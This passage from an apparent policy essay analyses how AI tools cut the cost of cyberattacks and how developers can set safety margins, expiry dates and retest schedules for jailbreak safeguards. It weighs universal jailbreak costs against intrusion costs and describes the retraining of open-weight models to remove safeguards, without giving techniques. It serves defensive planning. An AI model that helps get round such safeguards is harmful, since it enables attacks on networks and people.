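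Real attackers are already saving money this way. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so AI was mainly making existing attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

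### Attackers defined by money and headcount

At $168 a run, a hobbyist with $1,000 could pay for five attempts on a network like Zero Energy. RAND's 2024 definitions would still place this hobbyist in the lowest class of attacker by budget and headcount, but perhaps not by ability.

The $168 doesn't include the cost of getting a model without safeguards. At $14,200, FAR.AI's lower bound for the models it couldn't break, a universal jailbreak would cost about 85 times as much as the intrusion. That might deter an attacker planning a single intrusion, but a group that used the same jailbreak for 100 intrusions would pay only $142 extra for each, unless the developer found and fixed it first. Most of the protection against a cheap intrusion may therefore come from the price of the jailbreak and how quickly the developer fixes it.

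The Common Criteria's scores have a similar problem. In the earlier example, the easiest attack on a payment terminal scored 12 points, including six for needing an expert and two for taking two weeks. If an AI system let a layman do the same work in a day, the score would fall to four and the unchanged terminal would lose its rating.

Money and headcount still matter for some attacks. An AI model can't give a hobbyist an employee's badge, and a criminal group may still need people to launder a ransom or recruit an insider. Laboratory work may remain slow and expensive even for someone with good instructions. The old classes will therefore probably go out of date first for attacks carried out entirely on computers.

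One remedy is to add AI tools to the description of the attacker, so that "one professional with $10,000" becomes "one professional with $10,000, the best open-weight model and current hacking software". The developer would give its testers the same tools and update the list as better ones appeared. Another remedy is to define classes by what attackers can accomplish, such as taking over a patched network with no planted weakness, and then estimate who can now do it. The definitions would stay the same, but the developer would have to keep revising its estimate of how many people belong to each class.

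### Building codes in a changing climate

Structural engineers face a slower version of this problem, because the climate can change during a building's life. If all extreme winds became 5% faster, the return period of what had been the 700-year wind would fall to about 380 years, under the formula given earlier for places without hurricanes. A building designed for that wind would be as strong as before, but would face winds stronger than that almost twice as often.

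Building code writers can update the hazard maps in each new edition, but that mainly helps future buildings. Existing buildings have to rely on the margin they were built with. Engineers can usually accept this because the hazard changes over decades.

The AI tools available to attackers change within months. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. Task length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

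An AI developer can repair a hosted model overnight, whereas strengthening a finished building is slow and expensive. The developer can therefore manage with a smaller safety margin than an engineer, provided it finds out in time that the margin is gone.

### Margins, expiry dates and retesting

A developer can add a margin for growth by requiring its safeguards to withstand a stronger attacker than today's. If attackers' abilities double every *h* months and the next test is *t* months away, the margin should be a factor of 2^(*t*/*h*). With AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, a developer that tests every six months would need a factor of about 2.4, and one that tests every year would need about 5.9. These numbers are only illustrative, because AISI's estimate is based on the length of hacking tasks, which doesn't measure skill at jailbreaking.

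The same reasoning gives an expiry date. Suppose a test shows that breaking a safeguard costs *C*, the assumed attacker can spend *B*, and the cost of an attack halves every *h* months. The attacker will be able to afford it after

*t* = *h* × log₂(*C*/*B*)

If an attack costs $16,000 and the attacker has $1,000, the cost must halve four times before the attacker can afford it. That takes two years if the cost halves every six months, or one year if it halves every three months. The developer would do best to schedule the retest using the faster rate, because a late retest may leave a broken safeguard in use, which is worse than wasting some money on an early one. Even the earlier date is an upper limit, because someone could publish a jailbreak sooner.

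Scheduled retests should therefore come with rules for testing sooner. A new model version is one reason to do so, since newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol says the company adjusted what the models would refuse after it observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A developer that had relied on an unexpired result for GPT-6 Astra would have missed the problem. A changed filter, a newly published attack technique or a much better hacking tool would also justify a new test. The retest should include new attacks as well as the old ones.

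Retesting helps only if the developer can act on the result, and a developer can't recall open weights. Before publishing them, it should assume that users will retrain the model with the best tools available at the time, for as long as the model remains useful. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering dangerous material out of the training data worked well as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, but would not necessarily survive further training. If a safeguard can't survive further training, the developer has to judge the release by what the model can do without it.

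Open weights also limit how long a hosted model's safeguards matter. In 2026 AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. If the gap held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, an open model could perform about as well on cyber tasks sometime between March and June 2027. Attackers could then download a model with similar abilities, and OpenAI's filters would restrict access only to the abilities its newer models had added.
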